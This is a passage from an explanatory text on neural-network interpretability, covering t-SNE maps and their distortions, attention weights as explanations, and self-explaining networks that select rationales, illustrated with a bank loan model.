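This loss function penalises separating neighbouring points much more than placing distant points close together. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.01, its term adds about 0.23 to the loss. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the map gives it q = 0.1, its own term is about −0.02, and the mistake increases the loss only because the extra probability has to come from other pairs.

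The dots start at random positions near the centre, and t-SNE moves them by gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small correction that trains a network. The slope of the cost for dot i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and the dot moves in the opposite direction. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to springs. A spring pulls two dots together if they are too far apart for their similarity in the data, and pushes them away from each other if they are too close. For the first few dozen or few hundred steps, the software also multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, a trick called early exaggeration. Groups contract into tight balls, which leaves them space to move past one another.

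t-SNE mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits and separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using their labels. The three other methods shown alongside it left large overlaps. The function t-SNE minimises has many local minima, so a different random start can give a different map, but Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality varied little between runs.

### Why the width of a gap means little

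The weakness is in the first formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose a point has two others at squared distances of 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. Adding 10 to both squared distances changes the exponentials to e⁻¹¹ and e⁻¹⁴, but their ratio is the same, so the probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.05. The second point was twice as far away as the first, and now it is only 13% farther, at about 3.74 compared with 3.32. The perplexity is also unchanged, so t-SNE keeps the same σ and draws the same map.

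Points can move in this way if each is shifted by √(C/2) along an extra dimension of its own. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two extra dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. Random noise spread over many dimensions has roughly the same effect, since it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Ignoring this added amount can therefore be an advantage, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) acknowledge in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. It helps an engineer find faint groups under the noise, but it also discards the information she would need to tell how different the groups are.

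#### The same map from different data

Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is b − a divided by the larger of the two, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

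Suppose all squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them. The silhouette score is then (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 10 to every squared distance lowers the score to about 0.11, and adding 100 lowers it to about 0.015, but the t-SNE map does not change. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there is an "impostor" dataset with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes, and that t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both at every perplexity.

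They also built an impostor for a well-known biological dataset, PBMC3k, which describes 2,638 single cells with 50 numbers each. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, but a chart of the distances between cells shows clear blocks for the real data and much fainter ones for the impostor. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. The groups on its map are real, but the map makes them look far more distinct than they are.

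The PCA step that Zahavy and colleagues used breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets whose maps look similar after PCA even though their cluster strengths are very different.

#### Different maps from nearly the same data

The same cancellation causes the reverse problem, in which nearly identical datasets produce different maps. Suppose two datasets have the same number of points. If we add a huge constant to all the squared distances in both and shrink the results to a common scale, the points in each dataset become almost equally far apart. The two datasets are then nearly identical, but each still produces its original map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and obtained strikingly different maps by changing the distances by about 1% or less.

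They chose those changes deliberately, and ordinary measurement error may not do as much damage. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so maps of layers with hundreds of neurons are still at risk. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them correctly. When they added a single point at the overall average, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, which made the two clusters disappear from the map.

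#### Outliers that look ordinary

t-SNE tends to hide applicants who are unlike all the others, and these are exactly the cases the bank's engineer should check. However remote a point is, its neighbour probabilities still add up to 1, so it has to appear near something on the map. This drawback comes from the averaged pᵢⱼ, which Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced partly to give outliers a definite position.

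Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any input, there is a limit to how far t-SNE can place one dot from the rest. On a finished map of many points, the gap cannot be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, provided the rest is at least one unit wide. In their experiments, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while a plain PCA plot kept most of the frauds apart.

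### When clusters on the map are real

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE reveals every cluster if the clusters are round and well separated. Clusters are round if most distances within a cluster are nearly equal, and well separated if squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Under these conditions, early exaggeration very probably produces a map on which two dots from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside that cluster.

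The clusters may even overlap. For the standard bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, the radius is about √d, but the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the radius is about 100 and the centres need to be only about 10 apart. Simple linear projections need a separation comparable to the radius.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, had already shown that the dots of a cluster draw together exponentially fast during early exaggeration. Their proof did not guarantee that different clusters end up in different places, although they thought a collision extremely unlikely.

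These guarantees cover only part of everyday practice. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) point out that the proofs use an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas the usual setting is 12. The proofs also stop at the end of the exaggeration phase, and in Li and Mossel's experiments the map changed considerably after that. Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that their result covers the standard settings up to about 20,000 points, a sixth of the number in the Atari maps.

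More importantly, Arora and colleagues guarantee only that clear clusters in the data produce clear clusters on the map, whereas an engineer looking at a map needs to infer the clusters in the data from it. Linderman and Steinerberger support that inference by arguing that, with their settings, the map has as many clusters as the data. This is compatible with the impostors because Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its neighbour probabilities, which stay the same when every squared distance grows by a constant. The engineer may therefore count the clusters correctly without knowing how far apart they are.

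She also can't settle the matter by picking the map with the lowest cost. Li and Mossel prove that if there are more than three points, all equally far apart, the flat map with the lowest cost puts every dot in the same place. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, reproduce examples in which a map with a lower cost shows the clusters less accurately. They also argue that for symmetric data the cost has infinitely many distinct critical points, which are arrangements where the slope is zero and gradient descent could stop. Some of these show clusters that the data do not contain. The argument depends on two conjectures that nobody has yet proved in general.

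### How to check a map

A map is good evidence that the neighbour probabilities have some structure, but it does not reliably show the size of that structure. If two groups of loan applicants appear far apart, the engineer may suspect that the network represents them differently, but she should not conclude that the difference is large, or that no applicant in the picture is unusual.

She can measure the groups in the original lists of 100 activations. A silhouette score calculated from those lists would reveal a false group, but one calculated from the map would not. She can also redraw the map with other random starts and perplexities, and with a few applicants removed. A PCA plot also helps because it handles outliers better, though it can merge clusters that t-SNE separates. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using spectral clustering, a common grouping method, to confirm a t-SNE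 map, because early exaggeration may be doing nearly the same calculation.

Engineers at Nokia made such a check on a network that decodes radio signals. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for clusters in summaries of a layer's activations without using a map. Nearly everything fell into one large, incoherent cluster. They then drew a map with UMAP, a related method that also tries to keep neighbours together and showed several of the same faults in preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues. The dots formed a continuous path, ordered by signal strength relative to noise. This is plausible, since conventional receivers also adjust gradually as the signal gets worse. Clustering the data after reducing it with UMAP gave erratic results, so the team used UMAP only for pictures.

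Even an accurate map shows only what the activations contain, and the network may not use all of it. Applicants from one postcode might form a group because they have similar incomes and debts. The engineer has to change the postcode and run the network again to find out whether the score depends on it. Zahavy and colleagues had the same problem and used saliency maps, which indicated that the DQN's estimates depended partly on the pixels that display the game score. They proposed training a network without those pixels to investigate further.

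t-SNE accepts lists of numbers from any source, including cells, news articles and images, but a map of what a network has learned requires the network's activations. The bank's engineer has them, while a customer who merely sends inputs to someone else's model usually does not. Each map also describes one network. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that maps of this kind are common in research on game-playing agents, but that they depend on the internal representation of a single agent.

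The map covers a whole dataset at once, so it belongs with the global accounts, although it doesn't show how the network gets from activations to a score. Unlike methods that turn activations into words, t-SNE gives the refused applicant only a position among other dots, with no reason for the refusal. If she applied after the engineer drew the map, she isn't on it, because the original method has no rule for placing a new point.

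## Attention weights as an explanation from inside the model

To draw a t-SNE map, an engineer has to record a network's activations and run a separate program on them. Many networks also compute attention weights, which already look like an explanation of their output. For each input, the network gives every word of a text or region of a picture a weight that sets how much it contributes to the next step, and the weights add up to one. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether shading the words with the largest weights shows what the output was based on.

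### How attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used attention to translate English into French. Earlier networks encoded the whole English sentence as one vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and produced the French from that. Their quality dropped sharply on long sentences. The new network kept a separate vector for each English word. It computed these with two recurrent networks, which process words one at a time and update a running summary. One ran forwards and the other backwards, so each word's vector held information about the whole sentence, especially the neighbouring words.

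Before producing French word i, the network gives every English word j a score:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the English word's vector, sᵢ₋₁ is the network's state just before the new French word, and a is a small network that estimates how well the two match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The network then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

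cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The model uses cᵢ, a weighted sum of the English words' vectors, to choose the French word. Suppose the English words are "European", "Economic" and "Area", with scores of 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the words' vectors are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the weighted sum is about (0.86, 0.14), which is close to the vector for "Area".

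Training adjusted the scoring network along with the rest of the model to improve the translations, without labels showing which English word matched which French one. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the model scored 26.75, compared with 17.82 for a similar model without attention.

Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as grids, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, because the two languages usually put words in the same order. But when the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put its weight on "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it gave weight to both English words while producing "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

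*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) did the same for pictures. The network divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid and computes a new weight for each of the 196 cells every time it produces a word of the caption. When the weights are enlarged and laid over the photograph, they appear as a bright patch that moves from word to word. Xu and colleagues presented this as a way to see what the model "sees", and suggested using it to understand mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock.

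The bright patch is less direct evidence than it looks. The areas of the picture behind neighbouring grid cells overlap heavily, so the patch shows only roughly where the information came from. Training also included a penalty that pushed the network to spread its weight evenly over the picture in the course of a caption, so some of the patch's movement may come from the penalty rather than from what each word required.

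### Why the weights seemed to be a free explanation

The network multiplies its vectors by the attention weights, so they can't be wrong about the model in the way that LIME's surrogate, a separate model, can. They also require no extra computation. *Paying Attention to Attention* (Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, 2018) used an attention network to decide when an airline's chatbot should hand a customer over to a human. The customer was waiting, so there was no time for LIME's altered copies, but the network had already computed the attention weights. Staff saw the customer's messages shaded by weight and could look for the one that had caused the trouble.

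Some of these displays were useless because every message had about the same shade, so staff would have to read the whole conversation anyway. By one measure, the weights were nearly equal in 20% of the 1,268 conversations that needed a human, though the measure was loose enough to count weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 as nearly equal. Freeman and colleagues worked around this by tracking how the weights changed as the conversation went on.

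### Different weights, same output

The basic objection is that different attention weights can produce the same output. If two words have the same vector h, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9h + 0.1h = h, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 also give h. But a display of the weights would highlight a different word in each case.

Exact copies are rare, but the same thing happens without them. Suppose a text has 100 words and each vector has 64 numbers. A new set of weights gives the same sum if it satisfies 64 equations, one for each number, plus one more to keep the weights adding up to one. With 100 weights and 65 equations, there are at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum.

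A large weight can also multiply a vector that hardly matters. Suppose a bank's network processes a loan officer's notes, and its last step turns each word's vector into a risk score, multiplies that score by the word's attention weight, and adds up the results. "Payment" has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 0.2, so it contributes 0.14. "Missed" has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 2, so it contributes 0.6. The display would highlight "payment", although "missed" contributed about four times as much to the total risk score.

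Even the word labels on the display are doubtful, because the vector at the position of "payment" also contains information about the words around it, as in the translation network. The weight applies to that whole mixture, but the display shows it as a colour on one word.

### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

To test whether attention does mislead, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Another is leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted.

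They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention and gradients had a τ of 0.37, so they put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Attention and leave-one-out had a τ of about 0.30. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

All these figures come from networks with a recurrent encoder, the part that computes the word vectors. Jain and Wallace also tried a simple encoder that computes each word's vector separately. With this encoder, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across all the tasks, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent networks. This suggests that the main problem is that the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before attention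 is applied, as Jain and Wallace also suspect.

Disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say they do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. They also concede that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Even their main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part convincing.

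### Must a different set of weights change the prediction?

Jain and Wallace also expected that if attention explains a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. They took trained networks, kept the word vectors fixed and replaced the weights. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. They found other weights that put more emphasis on "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

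"Attention is not Explanation" found that, for many texts in every dataset, very different attention weights changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The clearest exception was a network that read hospital records for signs of diabetes. When it had detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record were enough to identify the diagnosis.

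Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected the inference from this experiment. A trained network computes its weights from the text, so one cannot swap them at will. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review, without showing that any single network would produce them all. They also had no baseline for how much the weights normally vary. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same network from eight random starting points, the weights for records without diabetes already varied a great deal.

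They also argued that one output can have several good explanations, so finding another does not refute the first. This works if an explanation is a plausible reason for the output, but less well if it is meant to identify what the network used, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word mainly responsible for the same output of the same network.

#### Training a rival network

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran the experiment they thought Jain and Wallace should have run. They trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

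TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network and b the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, and the second the difference between their weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ.

On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, but its attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. These alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one review at a time, but Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their existence should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation.

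That conclusion may even be too strong. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, just as a pocket calculator and Claude 3.5 Haiku do when they add, so the original's weights and the rival's might each describe their own network accurately. The experiment does show that a developer has considerable control over how the weights look. A bank could probably train a network whose attention avoids the applicant's postcode without changing its decisions much.

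#### What the weights contain

If a model's attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help any other model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple network that processes each word separately, without context. They gave it attention weights from different sources and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
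| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a rival network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most, and on film reviews the rival's weights were worse than equal weights. So ordinary training puts information about the important words into the weights. However, a word can be important for the task even if this network didn't rely on it, and the simple network's score doesn't show which is the case. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original weights.

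Some networks perform almost as well without learned attention weights. When every word was given equal weight, the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Anyone who plans to show attention weights to users could run this check first, since it takes little effort.

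### Does the decision depend on the highest weights?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. This is an easier test to pass than identifying the important words of the original text. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that the total was still one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

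Deleting the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than deleting a random one. On one of the four datasets, 8.7% of decisions changed only when the top item was deleted, and 1.3% only when the random one was. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither deletion changed the decision, even though the networks were often weighing ten sentences or fewer. Repetition may explain part of this. If four sentences in a question are about football, the network can lose one and still classify the question as sports, so the top sentence may have contributed a lot without being necessary.

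Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few deletions. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, here the rate at which the decision changes with each weight. In the notes example above, this is close to ranking words by risk score instead of by weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In some networks, the decision changed only after most of the attention had been deleted, so a display of the top few words would have shown the reader very little of what kept the decision from changing.

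The results again depended on the encoder. When the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, decisions changed much sooner. With no encoder, attention identified important items about as well as gradients did, or better.

Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, removed some of the ambiguity by studying tasks in which the answer depends on only one segment of the input, so it is clear where the weight should go. Ordinary training still produced networks that classified accurately while their weights failed to pick out that segment. Training methods that favour sparse weights, with most at or near zero, helped the weights pick it out.

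Together, these results show that attention is a noisy hint about what matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that its value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be faithful or only plausible. Someone who has been refused a loan needs a faithful explanation, and the evidence is mostly against relying on raw attention weights for that, especially when the encoder mixes information from different words.

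### What transformers changed

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with a single layer of attention over the words or sentences. Large language models use a design called the transformer, in which attention does much more of the work. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From each token's vector it computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to get weights, and uses the weights to add up the values:

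output = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Each layer of the network does this computation many times in parallel, in units called heads.

Models now have too many attention weights for a reader to look at them all, so someone has to choose which to display. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In a text of 100 tokens, each token can give weight to itself and every earlier token, which makes 5,050 weights per head and 727,200 in all.

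Many of the largest weights also fall on tokens with no particular meaning. Language models tend to give a large share of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, a pattern known as the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across this pattern while measuring how attention falls with distance. In a small Llama model, attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens, then levelled off at roughly a tenth of its level at five tokens back. At exactly 100 tokens back, it jumped to 3.7 times that five-token level because their sampling had hit the start of the text. A display of such a model's attention weights could therefore highlight the first word of almost any text.

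#### Heads with a recognisable job

Individual heads can be easier to understand. Researchers have found heads whose weights follow grammar, for example by linking a verb to its object. If a head does this across thousands of sentences, its weights support a global statement about the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports an argument that attention in transformers suits global explanation for this reason. It also cites a view that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

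But an attention head that follows grammar may not affect the model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention displays as post-hoc evidence that is useful for forming hypotheses, and argues that researchers must switch heads off to find out what those heads do. The same caution applies to groups on a t-SNE map.

#### Tracing weights through the layers

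In the upper layers of a transformer, the vector at each position already contains information from many tokens. Suppose the last layer gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "payment" and 0.1 to the position of "missed". If the layer below made the vector at "payment" from 80% "missed" and 20% "payment", and left the vector at "missed" unchanged, then "missed" supplies 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 of the total. A display of the last layer's weights would still highlight "payment".

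Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout that does this calculation through all the layers. It has to allow for residual connections, which copy each position's earlier vector forward and add it to the new one. Rollout averages each layer's weights W, over all its heads, with an identity matrix I, which stands for a position that keeps its own content:

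A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the matrices A of successive layers. In the example, the "payment" position now keeps half of its own content before adding the mixture, so its share of "missed" falls from 80% to 40%. The total for "missed" then falls from 0.82 to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. Assuming that half comes from each source has changed which word has the highest total.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They measured each token's importance by blanking it out. The correlation between these importance scores and raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. The correlation with rollout rose from layer to layer and reached 0.71 at the top. A related method, attention flow, treats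 the weights as the capacities of pipes and did about as well.

The gain mostly disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema used to classify film reviews. Correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that they had no benchmark of relevance independent of the network. Its own method combines attention with gradients and produces a separate map for each possible answer. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it would highlight the same words as evidence for a positive review and for a negative one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses rollout, describes it as an approximation, not the exact course of the vectors through the network.

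Other proposals correct the weights for the length of the vectors they multiply, or remove the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these and notes that other researchers had asked why so much effort should go into making attention faithful when other methods are designed to measure importance directly.

### Recent tests of attention in language models

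Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the tokens with the most attention are more important than tokens picked at random. They kept the 20% of tokens in a text with the most attention and either removed the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often this preserved the model's answer better than keeping a random 20%, using 50 random selections for each text. They tested seven language models on four tasks in English.

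In their small example, a model rates "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" 0.78 positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. When only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", are left, the rating is 0.72, so they preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference, or 79%. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the rating is 0.61, so the same two words preserve only 39% and look much less important.

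Whether the test deletes tokens or replaces them can reverse the result. When one Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, tokens chosen by attention beat random tokens in 86.4% of rounds with deletion but in only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% with either method. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, the two tests gave different results on whether attention was clearly better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting the result only when they match.

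In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, attention did worse than random tokens in four of the 28 combinations, while gradients did worse in 14. On short texts, gradients often picked out words such as "a". So in these models at least, a disagreement between attention and gradients may be stronger evidence against the gradients than against attention. Basu and Chakraborty also compared attention with words that people had marked as the reasons for an answer. In the three models tested, they found no detectable connection between how closely the highlighted words matched people's choices and how well those words passed the test of importance, so a display that looks sensible is no evidence that it is faithful.

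Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of small words and punctuation marks, which raised the attention they received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model did not get better at predicting text, and a larger Llama model may have got worse. In one model, however, replacing prepositions usually did more damage than replacing other words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that small words matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. They checked the increase in attention only at short range and ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds.

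*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when a model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages explain almost nothing about why a model disobeyed, though a single attention head could still have differed between the two cases.

### Do attention displays help the people who see them?

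Attention weights are widely used as explanations, whether or not they are faithful. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 on models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images. Attention was the most common source of explanations, and most of the studies had no systematic way to evaluate their explanations. The problem extends beyond attention, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem".

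In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts, the intended users, each sort 200 research articles by type of study with the help of a transformer that was nearly always right. The screen showed the model's predicted category and its probability, and in most conditions it also marked the words that received the most attention. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the marked words and the probability had been, from 1 to 5.

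The experts rated the probability above 4 on average for every type of article. Their ratings for the marked words were around 3 at most and often closer to 2. They preferred shading the words or changing their brightness to drawing bars under them, although bars are easier to read precisely. They felt least frustrated and thought they had performed best with no marking, perhaps because they already knew that screen, but shading made the work feel less demanding.

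Five people are too few for firm conclusions, and the study measured how helpful the marks seemed, not whether they led to better decisions. The low ratings may also be due to the choice of weights rather than to attention in general. Carvallo and colleagues took the weights from the last layer and averaged them over all the heads. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, averaged weights from the last layer were a poor guide to the important words.

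That choice of layer also shows that attention is far from a model explaining itself. The network computes the weights, but a person decides which ones to show, how to combine them and what the colours mean. Researchers have studied these displays much more than have the customer-service staff and doctors who are supposed to use them, so attention has mostly served as another tool for analysts.

Attention weights are also available only in some models. The loan network in the earlier examples has no attention layer, so the bank would have to redesign and retrain it to get them. Each applicant would then have a separate set of weights, and the engineer could make a global claim only about a head that behaved the same way for nearly everyone. Jain and Wallace see more promise in networks that show what a prediction is based on by first selecting a few words and then using only those words to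 answer.

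## Networks built to give reasons with their answers

The word-selecting networks that Jain and Wallace favour compute the answer from the words they select as the reason. Other networks compute the answer first, and an extra part then writes a sentence giving a reason for it.

Both designs display an answer with a reason beside it, but an engineer can tell them apart by deleting the reason. The answer stays the same if the network produces the reason afterwards, while a network that computes its answer from the reason has nothing left to compute it from.

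### Selecting the words first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews, which came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. One network, the generator, marks each word of a review as kept or dropped. The other, the encoder, predicts the rating from the kept words alone. Nobody shows the generator which words to keep. Training minimises the average of

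‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, y is the true rating, and zₜ is 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong ratings, the second long selections, and the third scattered ones. In the main test λ₂ was twice λ₁. Keeping three consecutive words in the middle of a review then adds 3λ₁ + 2 × 2λ₁ = 7λ₁ to the penalty, because z changes value twice. Keeping three isolated words adds 3λ₁ + 6 × 2λ₁ = 15λ₁, because z changes value six times. The generator therefore tends to keep whole phrases, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a high appearance rating.

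To check the selections, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence discussed. For appearance, 96% of the words the network kept were in sentences marked for that aspect, compared with 81% for an attention network that highlighted about as many words. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. The network's predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a network that used the full text.

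The percentages measure agreement with people, so they are evidence that the selections are plausible. The argument for faithfulness is that the encoder never receives the dropped words, but the choice of which words to keep can itself reveal the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the correct class is always certain from the input, and there are no more classes than features, a selector can signal the class by keeping a single feature. For example, a generator could infer from the whole review that the writer liked the beer, and then keep the word "the" for good reviews and "a" for bad ones. The encoder would learn this code, and the display would highlight only "the" or "a". *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a remedy, REAL-X, which adds noise to the selections so that the second network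 can't rely on such codes.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that a selector can also pass on information through what it leaves out. In the loan case, a selector could drop income whenever it is low, and the second network could learn to treat a missing income as a low one. A refused applicant's list of reasons would then omit income, even though her low income had raised her risk score. A penalty on long selections encourages this, because dropping income shortens the list.

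The beer generator clearly wasn't using a code as crude as "the" and "a", because its words were so often in the right sentences. But the test would not have detected a code made of words within those sentences.

### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from the linear model, where anyone can look up how much each input counts. They made it more powerful by letting the weights vary from one input to the next:

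f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, and a neural network computes the concept's weight θᵢ(x) for that input. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights, so the number of concepts, k, has to be small.

This form guarantees very little by itself. Take a single concept with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 2 the displayed weight is 2, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2. The output actually rises from 4 to 4.41, about twice as much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training:

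‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

∇f(x) is the output's true rate of change, and J(x) holds the rates at which the concepts change with the input. In the example the penalty at x = 2 is |4 − 2| = 2. A network with a low penalty behaves, near each input, like the linear model it displays, so two nearly identical applicants should get similar reasons. The penalty may reduce accuracy somewhat, and the designer chooses its weight.

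If experts don't supply the concepts, the network learns its own, and people have to guess what each one means from the training examples that activate it most. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

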